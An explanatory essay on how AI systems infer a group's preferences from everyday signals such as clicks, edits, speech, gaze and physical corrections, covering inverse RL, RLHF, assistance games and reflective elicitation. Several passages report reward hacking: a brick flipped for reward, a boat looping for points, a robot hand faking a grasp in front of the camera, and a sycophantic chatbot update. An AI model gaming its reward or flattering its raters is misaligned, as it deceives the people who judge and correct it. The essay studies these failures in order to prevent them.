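# Learning what a group of people wants from their everyday interaction with an AI system

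## What it means to learn a group's preferences instead of writing an objective

An AI system usually tries to maximise an objective function, a formula that scores outcomes. Sometimes a designer writes the formula, as when a robotics team awards points for lifting a brick. Sometimes a company uses a number it already counts, such as clicks. Since about 2000, researchers have also studied systems that instead start without knowing what people want and infer it from their behaviour. Most of that work concerns one person at a time. When several people share a system and want different things from it, the system must also decide what to do for the group as a whole.

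In the group version of the task, a system observes several people, infers what each of them wants, and chooses for them jointly. Someone then checks whether the result served them. Each person the system acts for is called a principal. The system observes principals through natural interfaces, which are channels people already use to express themselves, such as speech, text, edits, gestures or a group chat, rather than a rating form built for training. Much of what it observes is implicit feedback, which is behaviour that gives evidence of people's preferences even though nobody meant it as a rating. For example, a person who rephrases a request has probably just received a poor answer.

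A system that learns a group's preferences still maximises an objective, and that objective still depends on its designers' judgement. Before the system starts learning, the designers decide which signals it uses, which model of behaviour connects those signals to preferences, and which balancing rule turns several people's preferences into one choice. They make these decisions instead of writing the formula.

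### Five people and three restaurants

Suppose five colleagues eat together once a week and a shared assistant picks restaurant A, B or C. Their tastes fall into two camps, with these values for a meal at each place:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of three people | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Each of the other two | 0 | 8 | 5 |

The assistant sees only what people say and do, such as a groan in the chat, a changed booking, or a cheerful message after the meal. It never sees the table. From this limited evidence, it has to infer that there are two camps and who belongs to each.

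Even with this table, people could disagree about which restaurant the assistant should pick. Restaurant A has the largest total value, 30 against 28 for B and 10 for C, and a majority prefers it. But always picking A leaves two people with nothing every week. B gives everyone something but is the favourite of only two people. The totals also assume that a 10 means as much for one person as for another, which we can't establish from watching people choose lunch alone.

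### Where written objectives and ready-made metrics go wrong

The case for learning a group's preferences starts from what has happened when people wrote or picked the objective themselves. Much of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) defines reward hacking as discovering an effective but unintended way to obtain reward.

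Popov and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, ran into this problem while training a simulated robot arm to stack one Lego brick on another. The arm learned nothing from a reward for the finished stack alone, because random movement almost never produces a stack. The team therefore added smaller rewards of 0.125 for bringing the fingers to the first brick and 0.25 for grasping it, with 1 for the stack. The formula counted a brick as grasped if it was at least 3 cm above the table, on the reasoning that the arm could only get it there by gripping it. In one version, the formula measured the height from the wrong point on the brick, and the arm learned to collect the grasping reward by flipping the brick over.

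*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) explains that the reward measured the height of the brick's bottom face, which ends up on top when the brick is upside down. A reply to the copy on the forum LessWrong adds that the reward was a fixed amount for passing the 3 cm mark, so flipping the brick was enough to earn it. A fuller formula would also require the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the brick underneath. Designers easily leave out such conditions, and a better learning algorithm is more likely to find a way to earn the reward without meeting them. In the same project, Popov's team also found that the arm held on to the brick instead of stacking it, because letting go ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began.

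Using an existing metric saves the designer from writing an objective, but it doesn't remove the mismatch between the objective and the intended behavior. Dharna and colleagues cite CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which Amodei and colleagues trained an agent on the game's own score. The score included points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there indefinitely, catching fire and ramming other boats. It never finished the race but scored 20 percent higher than human players on average.

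A commercial product might use clicks as that score. Suppose a company builds the restaurant assistant and judges it by how often people tap on its suggestions. A tap is weak evidence of satisfaction, since a lurid photograph raises the count whether or not anybody enjoys the meal. A group that quarrels over the list and taps through it ten times scores better than one that accepts the first suggestion. The count also doesn't show who tapped, so five taps from one impatient colleague count the same as one tap from each of the five.

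### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and finds behaviour that maximises it. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) reversed the problem by starting with optimal behaviour and looking for the reward function it optimises. This is difficult because many reward functions fit the same behaviour. For example, a function that assigns zero to every outcome fits anything a person does, because it makes all behaviour equally good. Ng and Russell therefore began by describing all the reward functions under which a given course of behaviour is optimal. Choosing one of them requires further assumptions.

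Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the method practical by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as a driver's speed and distance to the car ahead. The designer supplies the features and the algorithm infers their weights from demonstrations, so it cannot learn a weight for a feature that is missing from the list. If the restaurant assistant has features for price and cuisine but none for noise, it will attribute a hard-of-hearing colleague's dislike of A to the price.

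People's behaviour can also give a false picture of what they want, even when the features are right. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, cite research showing that people want autonomous cars to drive less aggressively than they do. Their method allows for clumsy demonstrations by assuming that the probability of a demonstration is proportional to exp(β × reward), where β measures how closely people's actions follow their preferences. At zero they act at random, and at large values they almost always do what they like best. The formula treats departures from the best action as noise, which describes a slip of the joystick much better than a habit the driver doesn't want the car to copy.

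### Learning from comparisons

People can often recognise what they want without being able to demonstrate it. For example, few people could steer a many-jointed robot through a backflip, but almost anyone can pick the better of two attempts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that uses such judgements to train an agent. A person watches pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent acting, and marks the better one, calls a tie or declines to compare them. The method fits a reward model to those judgements, which is a learned function that predicts how much people would like an output. The agent trains to maximise the predicted reward while the person continues to compare new clips.

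The model of behaviour is explicit. If R₁ and R₂ are the predicted rewards of two clips, the probability that a person prefers clip 1 is

P(1 over 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

When two options have equal rewards, the predicted chance that a rater picks either one is 50 percent. A lead of 1 raises the chance of picking the higher-reward option to 73 percent, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88 percent. Training adjusts the rewards until these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible. The team also assumed that raters answer at random 10 percent of the time, which caps every prediction at 95 percent.

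With 700 human comparisons per task, the agents came close to matching ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robot tasks, although they never saw the true reward. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were mixed, and in Qbert the agent failed to beat the first level. The backflip took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that staff spent two hours writing a reward formula for the same trick and got a less elegant flip. The researchers judged the backflip clips themselves, so the result shows how well the method conveys a goal that its users already had clearly in mind.

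For the other tasks, contractors compared clips after reading a description of one or two sentences, and the designer's wording became part of the objective. The instructions for a four-legged robot asked them to prefer clips in which the robot was "standing upright", and it then learned markedly better than it did from automatic comparisons based on the true reward.

The method also fits one reward function to everybody. Christiano et al. list inconsistency between contractors among the possible reasons human feedback trailed automatic feedback on most of the Atari games. When studying a group, that inconsistency may be exactly what we want to learn about. If three of the five colleagues choose A and two choose B, the formula turns the 60 percent share into a lead of about 0.4 for A, a mild preference that describes none of the five.

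The method later became standard for chatbots under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes how developers train a reward model on comparisons pooled from many crowdworkers, then train the language model to score highly on it. ChatGPT and Claude both depend on this kind of data.

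### Assistance games

In an assistance game, the person acts alongside the machine instead of only judging its behaviour, as in learning from comparisons. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) defines a game in which a human and a machine act in the same environment and receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state of the environment, a_H and a_R are the human's and machine's actions, and θ is the goal, which only the human knows at the start. The machine picks actions that maximise expected total reward over the goals that remain plausible given what the human has done so far. Because the reward depends on θ and not on the person's approval, the machine gains nothing by fooling the person, while asking a clarifying question can be worth the time it takes.

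Fern and colleagues in 2014 and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in 2016 introduced the idea. For years researchers could solve only very simple versions, most with around ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues scaled it up to the building game Minecraft, where the goal could be any of more than 10^400 structures. The human player sees a blueprint of a house that the assistant can't see. A neural network predicts the blueprint and the human's next moves, and a search procedure uses those predictions to plan the assistant's actions.

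In a study with real players, they had to place or break significantly fewer blocks with the assistant than when building alone. Players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, against 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper and 4.0 for a human expert. It also learned from corrections. When it had built a wall one block too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others, although the player had not given it a rating or an explanation.

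The designers still supplied much of this. They chose the collection of houses from which the game draws its goals and scored progress by counting the block changes still needed. They also had to supply a model of how people play, and they tried eight. The models that assumed near-optimal play predicted real builders poorly. The one they adopted combined planning with imitation of 18 recorded sessions by five people. The method also assumes a single shared goal, which the five colleagues do not have.

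### Gaming a learned reward

An agent can exploit a learned reward much as it exploits a written one. In one of the 2017 experiments on comparisons, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object while people judged it through a single camera. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be grasping. OpenAI fixed this case by adding visual cues that helped the judges estimate depth.

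Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, document a failure that is harder to notice. They trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using a reward model that scores camera images, and then ran the result on a physical arm. Success rose from 10.8 to 17.5 percent of trials, but openings of the wrong drawer rose from 8.3 to 24.2 percent. When the same training used the simulator's record of whether the task was complete, success reached 20.0 percent and wrong-drawer openings stayed near their old level, at 10.0 percent. Most failed attempts get nowhere and score low, but opening the wrong drawer looks like progress and scores well, so training with the reward model turned low-scoring failures into both successes and wrong-drawer openings. Anyone tracking only the success rate would have missed the increase in wrong-drawer openings. Similarly, the average for a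 group of five could rise while two members do worse.

Fresh feedback is a partial remedy. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so its rallies went on indefinitely. They concluded that feedback has to continue while the agent learns. This favors learning from everyday interaction, because people keep correcting a system for as long as they use it.

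### Whose preferences, and by what rule

Someone has to decide whose feedback counts, however much feedback an organisation collects. Lambert and colleagues hold the organisation that builds an application responsible for whose preferences it includes and how it weighs them. Stanford's textbook *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) says that technical choices at every stage of the process embed value judgements. For example, an assistant that reads only the group chat gives extra weight to talkative colleagues before any learning begins, and one that treats silence as contentment will misread a colleague who has given up complaining.

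Learning a group's preferences does more than hide the designer's influence, even though the designer still chooses how to balance those preferences. A balancing rule is short enough to publish and dispute, and it can serve people whose tastes the designer never knew, whereas a hand-written formula for a good lunch would have to anticipate those tastes. But the gain depends on designers stating their choices openly, and fitting a reward model to merged comparisons does not make those choices explicit.

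Several research programmes address parts of the problem of learning a group's preferences. Work on multi-principal assistance games extends the assistance game to several people whose goals differ and who may gain by misstating them. Other researchers learn from deployed conversations, using the corrections, rephrasings and complaints that chatbot users produce anyway. Research on social choice for alignment applies ideas from the theory of voting. For instance, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use pairwise comparisons to infer which mixtures of opinion a population could contain, and aim for a policy that reflects those proportions instead of favouring the most widely held view. Developers of group assistants work on systems that have to answer several people at once in a shared chat or meeting.

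## Choosing which behaviour to observe and what to ask

The assistant for the five colleagues could count taps on its suggestions, read the group chat or ask everyone what they want. Schnabel et al. (2020) contrast implicit feedback, which a system collects passively, with explicit feedback, which it has to ask for. Passive collection produces far more data, because people skip most requests that take effort. But explicit feedback lets the designer ask directly about what they need to know, instead of guessing why someone clicked.

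The table compares the main signals. Dwell time is how long a person stays on an item.

| Signal | How often it occurs | What it can reveal | Cost to the person | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks and dwell time | Constantly in feeds and lists, rarely in chatbots | Which of the displayed options drew attention | None | Curiosity, habit and position on the screen also produce clicks |
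| Thumbs and star ratings | Rarely | A verdict on one output | A moment | Few people rate, and many avoid harsh ratings |
| Edits | Often in writing and coding tools | What was wrong and what should replace it | Work the person would do anyway | People leave in what they can tolerate, and fix errors as well as matters of taste |
| Follow-up messages | Often in chat | Whether an answer missed, and sometimes why | Little or none | A new request can look like a complaint |
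| Speech and interruptions | Throughout a spoken conversation | Timing and tone as well as words | None | An interruption can mean eagerness or annoyance |
| Gaze and mouse movement | Continuously | Which parts a person read, and for how long | No effort, but a loss of privacy | Confusing text also holds attention |
| Physical actions and corrections | Whenever a person and a machine share a task | What the person did instead of the alternatives | Work the person would do anyway | People slip, or do what is easiest to reach |
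| Answers to questions | Only when the system asks | Reasons, and views on options the person has never tried | Time and thought | Wording and suggestions shape the answer |

### Clicks and written descriptions

A system that learns from clicks needs an assumption about what a click means. *IncVNM* (2026), which describes a recommender for products with uncertain outcomes, uses the order in which people click. It assumes that a shopper opens the most interesting product first, returns to the list, opens the next most interesting one, and stops when nothing else appeals. Each clicked product then counts as at least as good as the next one clicked, and the last one clicked counts as at least as good as everything left unclicked. If someone opens two restaurants from a list of eight, the system records that the first is at least as good as the second, and that the second is at least as good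 as each of the other six. The system gets these seven comparisons from two clicks made during ordinary browsing.

These comparisons depend entirely on the assumption about how people browse. People also click on whatever is at the top, and they can't click on a restaurant they scrolled past without noticing. On a shared account, the first click might come from one colleague and the second from another, and the system would record a preference that nobody holds.

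*When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compares clicks with stated interests for 698 readers of a news service. For 77 percent of them, the category they clicked on most was one they had listed as an interest. But the average overlap between all listed and clicked categories was only 0.23, where overlap is the number of categories in both sets divided by the number in at least one. A reader who lists four categories, clicks on seven and has two in common would score 0.22. Of the 11,440 clicks that the researchers could compare with the same day's recommendation list, only 11 percent were on an article from that list. A system that learned only from reactions to its own suggestions would have missed most of these readers' choices.

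People can also describe their tastes in writing. Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe (2026), in *Text as the Richest Preference Signal*, compared free-text profiles with records of which items people had interacted with. Such records are usually used for collaborative filtering, which predicts what a person will like from the choices of people with similar histories. It works poorly for new users, a problem known as cold start. Predictions from text were substantially better for these users and stayed competitive as their histories grew. Simple combinations of the two sources, together with a table of features that a language model extracted from the text, consistently predicted best.

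Cruz and colleagues explain that text has an advantage because people form preferences over the features of items rather than over the items themselves. A colleague who writes "somewhere quiet where I can get a vegetarian main" has given an opinion that applies to every restaurant in town, including any that open later. It might take dozens of bookings to infer the same preferences from behaviour, and if all the quiet places were expensive, the bookings couldn't show whether the colleague cared about quietness or price. The extracted table kept most of the predictive value of the text, and a person can read and correct a short list of features. *Large Language Models are Competitive Near Cold-start Recommenders* (2023) had already reported that written preferences could compete with item-based methods when histories were short.

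Written preferences don't always help, however. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) tests whether people's written wishes for AI improve predictions of which AI responses they go on to reward. Neither these wishes nor people's descriptions of themselves reliably improved the predictions, since the 95 percent confidence intervals for both effects included zero. One likely reason for the difference is how specific the text is. A restaurant profile describes features that vary from one restaurant to the next, whereas a wish for honest and useful answers usually fits both responses when both are good. If so, the assistant should ask about noise and spice rather than what its users value in a lunch.

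### Ratings, edits and follow-up messages

Few people use thumbs buttons, though these seem to avoid the guesswork because a person presses one to express a view. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez et al., 2026) cites earlier work that puts the share of chatbot users who give such feedback at 1 to 3 percent. At that rate, the five colleagues would probably give no ratings in an ordinary month, and any they did give might all come from one person with strong opinions.

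People also give higher ratings than their opinions warrant. Garg and Johari (2019), in *Designing Informative Rating Systems*, note that over 90 percent of the eBay sellers in one sample had ratings that were at least 98 percent positive, which gives buyers little help in choosing between them. They ran a randomised trial on an online labour market where employers rate the people they hire. Some employers saw verbal scales instead of the usual stars, with options from "terrible" to "best possible!" or from "much worse" than expected to far better. According to Stanford Engineering, less than 40 percent of workers then got the top rating, and at least half got the equivalent of two to four stars. Garg and Johari suspect that people find harsh reviews painful to give. Among colleagues, the pressure to be kind could be stronger, because the person who chose the restaurant may be able to see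 the rating.

The layout of a feedback screen also affects the data. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026) gives the example of InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. Its raters ranked four to nine responses at once instead of comparing two. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so four responses give 6 and nine give 36. These comparisons are not independent, because one careless placement affects every pair that includes that response, so OpenAI trained on each ranking as a single unit. Shi also describes DxHF, an interface that breaks two long responses into individual claims and links the corresponding ones, so that raters can find the differences without reading both texts in full.

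Even a sincere rating can be a poor guide to what helps the person giving it. People may press thumbs-up because an answer flatters them, and OpenAI's use of such ratings contributed to the sycophantic GPT-4o update that it withdrew in 2025.

An edit contains more information than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. When someone changes "Restaurant A, 7 pm" to "Restaurant B, 6 pm", the system gets the rejected plan and a better one, and the change shows that both the restaurant and the time were wrong. People edit for their own benefit, so giving this feedback takes no extra effort. But most people stop editing once a text is good enough, so the parts they leave alone may be anything from excellent to barely acceptable. In a shared document, the last person to edit may also have undone what somebody else wanted.

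Follow-up messages are more common than edits in a chatbot, and researchers have developed several algorithms for turning these messages into training data. But follow-ups are also more ambiguous than edits. "What about somewhere closer?" might mean that the first suggestion was bad, or that the person liked it but then realised they had less time than they thought.

### Speech and interruptions

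Spoken conversation has timing as well as words. People talk over each other, hesitate, and murmur agreement while someone else is speaking, and there is often no clear boundary between their turns. *Aligning Spoken Dialogue Models from User Interactions* describes an attempt to learn from such conversations with Moshi, a voice chatbot that can listen and talk at the same time.

The researchers built a dataset of more than 150,000 preference pairs from recorded multi-turn conversations. A second AI model picked out bad replies by Moshi and proposed better ones, and each bad reply and its replacement formed a pair. The pairs cover both what Moshi said and when it said it, so the training could discourage a correct answer that interrupted the user. After training on these pairs, Moshi was more factual, safer and better suited to the context. People who evaluated the deployed model found that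 the improvement extended to whole conversations.

The users in these recordings never indicated which reply they preferred. The AI judge chose the preferred replies, using realistic situations from the users' conversations. The 150,000 pairs are therefore good evidence that everyday speech is useful training material, but weak evidence that a system can tell from an interruption what the person interrupting wanted. A system for a group would also have to work out who was interrupting whom.

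Asking people to rate speech is feasible, but reliable ratings take several raters. *Same Words, Different Judgments* compares ratings of the same content as text and as audio for 100 prompts. Audio preferences were as reliable as text preferences, at about 0.80 for the average of about nine raters, where 1 is perfect. The standard formula for averaging raters implies a reliability of only about 0.31 for one person's rating. People also judged the two formats differently, so a reward model trained on written transcripts may not predict how listeners react.

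### Gaze and mouse movement

Chang and colleagues looked for a signal that chatbot users produce constantly. Search engines and shops learn from clicks, but a chatbot's answer often contains nothing to click on. The team built a website where crowdworkers chose topics, asked at least three questions on each and rated the answers. In about half the tasks, two language models answered side by side and the worker marked the better answer. In the others, a single model answered and the worker compared its latest answer with the previous one. Roughly ten times a second, the site recorded the mouse position and used the worker's webcam to estimate where they were looking. After quality checks, the data covered 1,336 questions from 59 of the 83 workers.

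The researchers used these records to calculate features such as how long a worker spent on each answer and how far into it they read. They trained a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict which of the two answers the worker preferred. Reward models that used only the text were right about 55 percent of the time, barely better than chance, because both answers usually looked fine to someone who didn't know the topic. With gaze and mouse features, accuracy rose to 64 percent. Workers tended to spend longer on answers they liked and to read further into them.

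The researchers measured this on 695 side-by-side comparisons, repeatedly training on four fifths of the data and testing on the remaining fifth. But they chose the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the test comparisons, which tends to inflate the result. When they kept every feature, accuracy was 61 percent, which is probably the fairer figure and makes the gain about six points instead of nine. Also, 27 people completed 80 percent of the tasks, so the model may partly have learned their habits.

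Mouse data was more useful than gaze data. Removing the gaze features lowered the model's accuracy from 64 to 63 percent, while removing the mouse features lowered it to 61 percent. For long answers, the mouse followed the gaze closely because workers had to move it into the text box to scroll. For short answers, the two were only weakly related, and the model relied more on gaze. The usefulness of mouse data therefore depends on the page layout, and would be much lower in a product that fits every answer on one screen.

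The team then used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models to produce preferred answers more often. Another AI model scored the results from 1 to 10. Training on predictions from text alone raised the average score by 0.12. Predictions that used the mouse but not gaze raised it by 0.35, while adding gaze reduced the gain to 0.19, possibly because the webcam estimates were noisy. Training on the workers' own stated choices raised the score by only 0.11, but the comparison is not quite fair to those choices, because only the predictions came with a level of confidence that the training could use. Human judges also checked the results, but only for one model and 30 prompts.

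The workers in this study knew they were being recorded, had to spend at least 90 seconds on each topic and were there to evaluate answers. Someone at work who asks a chatbot for a restaurant may glance at the first line and leave satisfied, but the model would score that short reading time as a failure. Researchers can reduce such errors by collecting explanations alongside the traces. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) describes a system that records what evaluators inspected, in what order and for how long, and then asks them which criteria and trade-offs decided their judgement. It accepts "neutral" as an answer, so that people who see no difference don't have to invent a preference.

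### Physical actions and corrections

When a person works alongside a machine, as with the Minecraft assistant, their actions are evidence of what they want. In *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*, Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a kitchen task in which a robot fetches ingredients and a person assembles a pizza. The person can press buttons to approve or disapprove of what the robot does, but people busy cooking don't want to teach all the time, so the method also learns from their actions.

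One approach assumes that the same preferences guide the person's own work and what they want the robot to do. It treats each action the person takes as better than the other actions available at that moment. Pressing an approval button likewise means that the robot's action was better than the alternatives. Pressing a disapproval button is less informative, since it means only that some other action would have been better. In simulations, combining the button presses with the person's own actions improved the robot's estimates of their preferences, and tests with real users showed a similar trend.

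The shared preferences are the weak point of this method if it is applied to a group. A person who takes the nearest ingredient because a better one is out of reach will seem to prefer the nearest one. When two people assemble the same pizza, each may be making room for the other, so neither acts as they would alone.

### Engagement and satisfaction

All these signals can accurately record what people did and still misrepresent what they want. This matters most for feeds, which *CTRL-Rec* (2025) describes as mainly optimising for engagement, such as likes, clicks and replies. Platforms also use surveys and user controls, but these get too few responses to have much influence.

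Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a person with two sets of preferences. On impulse, the person responds to whatever is in front of them. On reflection, they weigh an item's value against what else they could do with the time. Impulse can keep them scrolling when, on reflection, they would stop. The platform in the model aims to make its users happy, but its only data is how long they stay.

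Engagement can rise while the person using an app becomes worse off. Suppose, as a simplified case, that someone opens an app for one useful item worth 5 to them, and looking at each item takes time worth 1. After each item, impulse leads them to look at another with probability p, so they look at 1/(1 − p) items on average. If p is 0.5, they look at two items and the visit is worth 5 − 2 = 3. If the platform finds more tempting content and p rises to 0.8, they look at five items and gain nothing. At 0.9 they look at ten, five times as many as at first, and end up 5 worse off than if they had never opened the app. Someone who notices that they are worse off may delete the app, so engagement can climb steadily and then suddenly drop to zero.

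More engagement is not always bad in this model. If the platform adds useful items instead of tempting ones, people stay longer and are better off. But time on the app rises in both cases, so a platform that measures only time can't tell the two cases apart, however much data it has. It needs a different kind of evidence, such as whether people say afterwards that the visit was worthwhile.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli and colleagues (2025) compared the posts that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm chose for each participant with the latest posts from accounts the participant followed, and asked the participants about both. The algorithm showed more emotionally charged posts and more posts hostile to political opponents, and participants said these posts made them feel worse about the other side. Participants did not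 prefer the political posts that the algorithm chose.

The researchers also worked out what would happen if Twitter ranked posts by what readers said they wanted. Readers would see less anger and hostility, but possibly more posts that agreed with their existing views. So ranking by stated preferences also has side effects, which could matter to people other than the reader. The results concern one platform and one version of its algorithm, but they are still a strong reason not to treat clicks as a measure of satisfaction, because the same people gave both kinds of evidence and the two disagreed.

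### Asking people what they want

If behaviour is ambiguous, a system can ask people what they want. *CTRL-Rec* lets people type requests in ordinary language and combines these with engagement data, so that someone can ask for less of a topic they keep clicking on. But writing a good request is hard, since people forget exceptions and may not know which features matter until they see examples. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues have a language model question the person instead. It can ask open questions or make up borderline cases for the person to decide. In experiments on recommending content, validating email addresses and moral reasoning, the answers were often more informative than instructions or labels that people wrote unaided. Participants found it less work, and the questions raised considerations they hadn't thought of.

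People can still misjudge their own preferences, as *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) reports for help with writing. They may also have no settled preference yet. Someone who has never eaten Ethiopian food can't say how sour they like the bread. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, start from the idea that in unfamiliar situations people form preferences by thinking about them. They built a system called Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment, which helps a person work out what they mean by a value and then judges an agent's behaviour by that meaning. It works as follows:

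1. The system sorts recordings of an agent's behaviour into clusters of similar ones and picks the recording closest to the centre of each cluster. A handful of examples then covers most of the range.
2. The person names a value, such as respect, and explains whether each example fits it.
3. A language model uses the explanations to guess which features the person is relying on, and suggests others they might consider. The person explains why each one does or doesn't matter. If this changes their mind, they go back to the examples.
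4. Once the person's view is stable, the model goes through a second set of recordings. For each, it estimates the probability p₁ that the behaviour fits the person's definition and the probability p₀ that it doesn't. Its uncertainty is U = 1 − |p₁ − p₀|, which is 1 when the two are equal and 0.1 when they are 0.95 and 0.05. The system asks about the most uncertain recording, adds the answer to the conversation and repeats until the highest uncertainty falls below a threshold.
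5. To judge new behaviour, the model takes the whole conversation as input and gives a reward of 1 if p₁ is greater than p₀, and 0 otherwise.

Blair and colleagues tested the system in two studies, running each loop once to save time. In the first, 21 people defined respectful behaviour for an agent that gathers apples on a small grid where each agent has its own orchard. Everyone then labelled the same 50 scenarios to test how well the system predicted their judgements. The comparison system chose examples in the same way and collected explanations, but held no reflective dialogue. Balanced accuracy was 68 percent with reflection and 59 percent without. This measure averages the success rates on respectful and disrespectful cases, so a system that always gives the same answer scores 50 percent. In the second study, nine people decided what an autonomous car should do in accidents where someone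 would be harmed, and accuracy was 65 percent with reflection and 53 percent without.

Those gains are encouraging, but it isn't clear that reflection caused all of them. Only 7 of the 21 people in the first study, and 1 of the 9 in the second, changed their minds and went back through the examples. Most of the benefit must therefore have come from the extra explanation the dialogue drew out of people whose views didn't change. The second study is also small, and its result is only borderline significant.

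Labelling examples can be a better use of a person's time than a dialogue. In the accident study, a small neural network trained on 30 labels from one person reached 79 percent, compared with 65 percent for the dialogue. The dialogue took about 18 minutes on average, while 30 labels would take about seven, since people labelled all 50 scenarios in about 12. In the apple study the dialogue did better, and the same kind of network reached only 59 percent. People there used 12 different features to decide what was respectful, from staying in one's own orchard to collecting rubbish before apples, and a network was unlikely to learn such rules from 30 examples. The dialogue system ran on GPT-3.5, which is far behind current models, so a new test would probably favour the dialogue more.

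The apple study also shows why it matters to ask people separately. A network trained on the pooled labels of all 21 participants scored 48 percent, no better than chance, despite having 21 times as much data as each individual network. In the accident study, where people agreed more, the pooled network reached 77 percent.

A system that helps people form preferences can also influence what those preferences are. Several participants in the apple study changed their definition of respect after the language model suggested features they hadn't mentioned. Some of them may have come closer to what they would believe after long thought, and others may just have accepted a plausible suggestion. The accuracy figures don't show which happened, because participants labelled the test scenarios after the dialogue, and accuracy would also rise if the model's suggestions moved people towards views that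 were easier for it to predict. A fairer test would be to ask people again some weeks later, or to have a second group reflect without suggestions.

Moral Graph Elicitation, introduced in *What Are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024), extends this kind of interview to many people. A chatbot asks each person how an AI system should respond in a specific situation, then what they would pay attention to in choosing well. It summarises the answer as a short description of a value. Other participants look at pairs of these values and say whether someone who moved from one to the other would have become wiser about that situation. Their judgements form the links of a graph, which is used to identify the values that people consider wisest in a given context.

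This adds two things to a reflective dialogue with one person. First, the interviewer looks for the reason behind a position, which people who disagree about a verdict may share. A colleague who vetoes restaurant A might say they want everyone to be able to follow the conversation, and those who love A could agree with that. Second, comparing values afterwards lets people respond to each other's reasons, which they can't do in private interviews.

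In a trial with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive questions, including one about abortion advice, 89 percent of participants felt well represented and 89 percent thought the resulting graph was fair. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest, although nobody had marked them as experts. Participants were judging the process, and the researchers did not train a model on the graph, so the trial can't show whether people would like the resulting behaviour. The process also takes too much effort for small decisions such as choosing a weekly lunch, and makes most sense for rules that will affect many decisions.

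### Consent and personal details

People are least likely to know about the signals that take them no effort to give, since few think of moving a mouse across a page as expressing an opinion. Chang and colleagues obtained consent, kept no video and removed worker identities before releasing their data. They warn that their results could encourage companies to track mouse or eye movements without permission.

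Chatbots already store a lot of what users tell them. *ChatGPT knows everything about its users* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes an account in the magazine Futurism of research on ChatGPT's memory, the feature that keeps notes about a user from one conversation to the next. ChatGPT had created 96 percent of the memories without the user asking it to. About 28 percent contained personal data as European data protection law defines it, and 52 percent contained psychological insights about the user. People who talk to a chatbot as they would to a friend may have given it a profile of themselves without ever deciding to.

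It is hard to learn preferences without learning personal facts. A colleague who always avoids pork, or who skips lunch for one month of the year, has probably revealed their religion. Someone who asks about gluten may have revealed an illness. The assistant needs to know what each person can eat, but not why. A designer could have it store "no gluten" and discard the conversation. The designer could also let people see their own entries, so that they can delete them or correct mistakes, such as an entry saying that someone dislikes restaurant A when they only disliked the noise.

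Permission from one member of a group doesn't cover the others. Werdmuller suspects that chatbots profile the people their users talk about as well as the users themselves, and this is almost unavoidable in a group chat. If four colleagues let the assistant read the chat and the fifth refuses, it will still read what the four write about the fifth. It could ignore everything about that person, but it would then choose restaurants based only on the other four's preferences. To avoid penalising people for protecting their privacy, it needs to give them another way to share their preferences, such as a private form with three or four questions about food.

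## Estimating one person's preferences from ordinary interaction

To learn from a groan, a changed booking or a rephrased request, an assistant needs an assumption about how people's preferences affect what they do. Most methods assume that people usually choose what they prefer. For now, we assume that the assistant can identify the colleague it is observing and only has to estimate what that person wants.

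### Behaviour as a noisy choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat everything a person does as a choice from a set of options. The probability that the person picks option c is

P(c) = exp(β × value of c) / (the sum of exp(β × value) over all the options).

The first section's formula for demonstrations has the same form, and β again measures how reliably the person picks what they prefer. The formula for comparing two video clips is the special case with two options and a β of 1.

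To apply the formula, a designer has to specify the person's options and the outcome of each. For example, someone who switches off a robot could have left it running. Switching it off makes the robot stop where it is, and leaving it on lets it finish what it had planned, so the person has revealed that they prefer the robot to stop. Jeon and colleagues apply the same method to spoken instructions, to pushing a robot's arm, and to a neat row of shoes by the door, which shows that somebody cared enough to line them up. In the lunch example, changing a booking from A to B is a choice between two restaurants, while groaning in the chat is a choice between groaning and keeping quiet.

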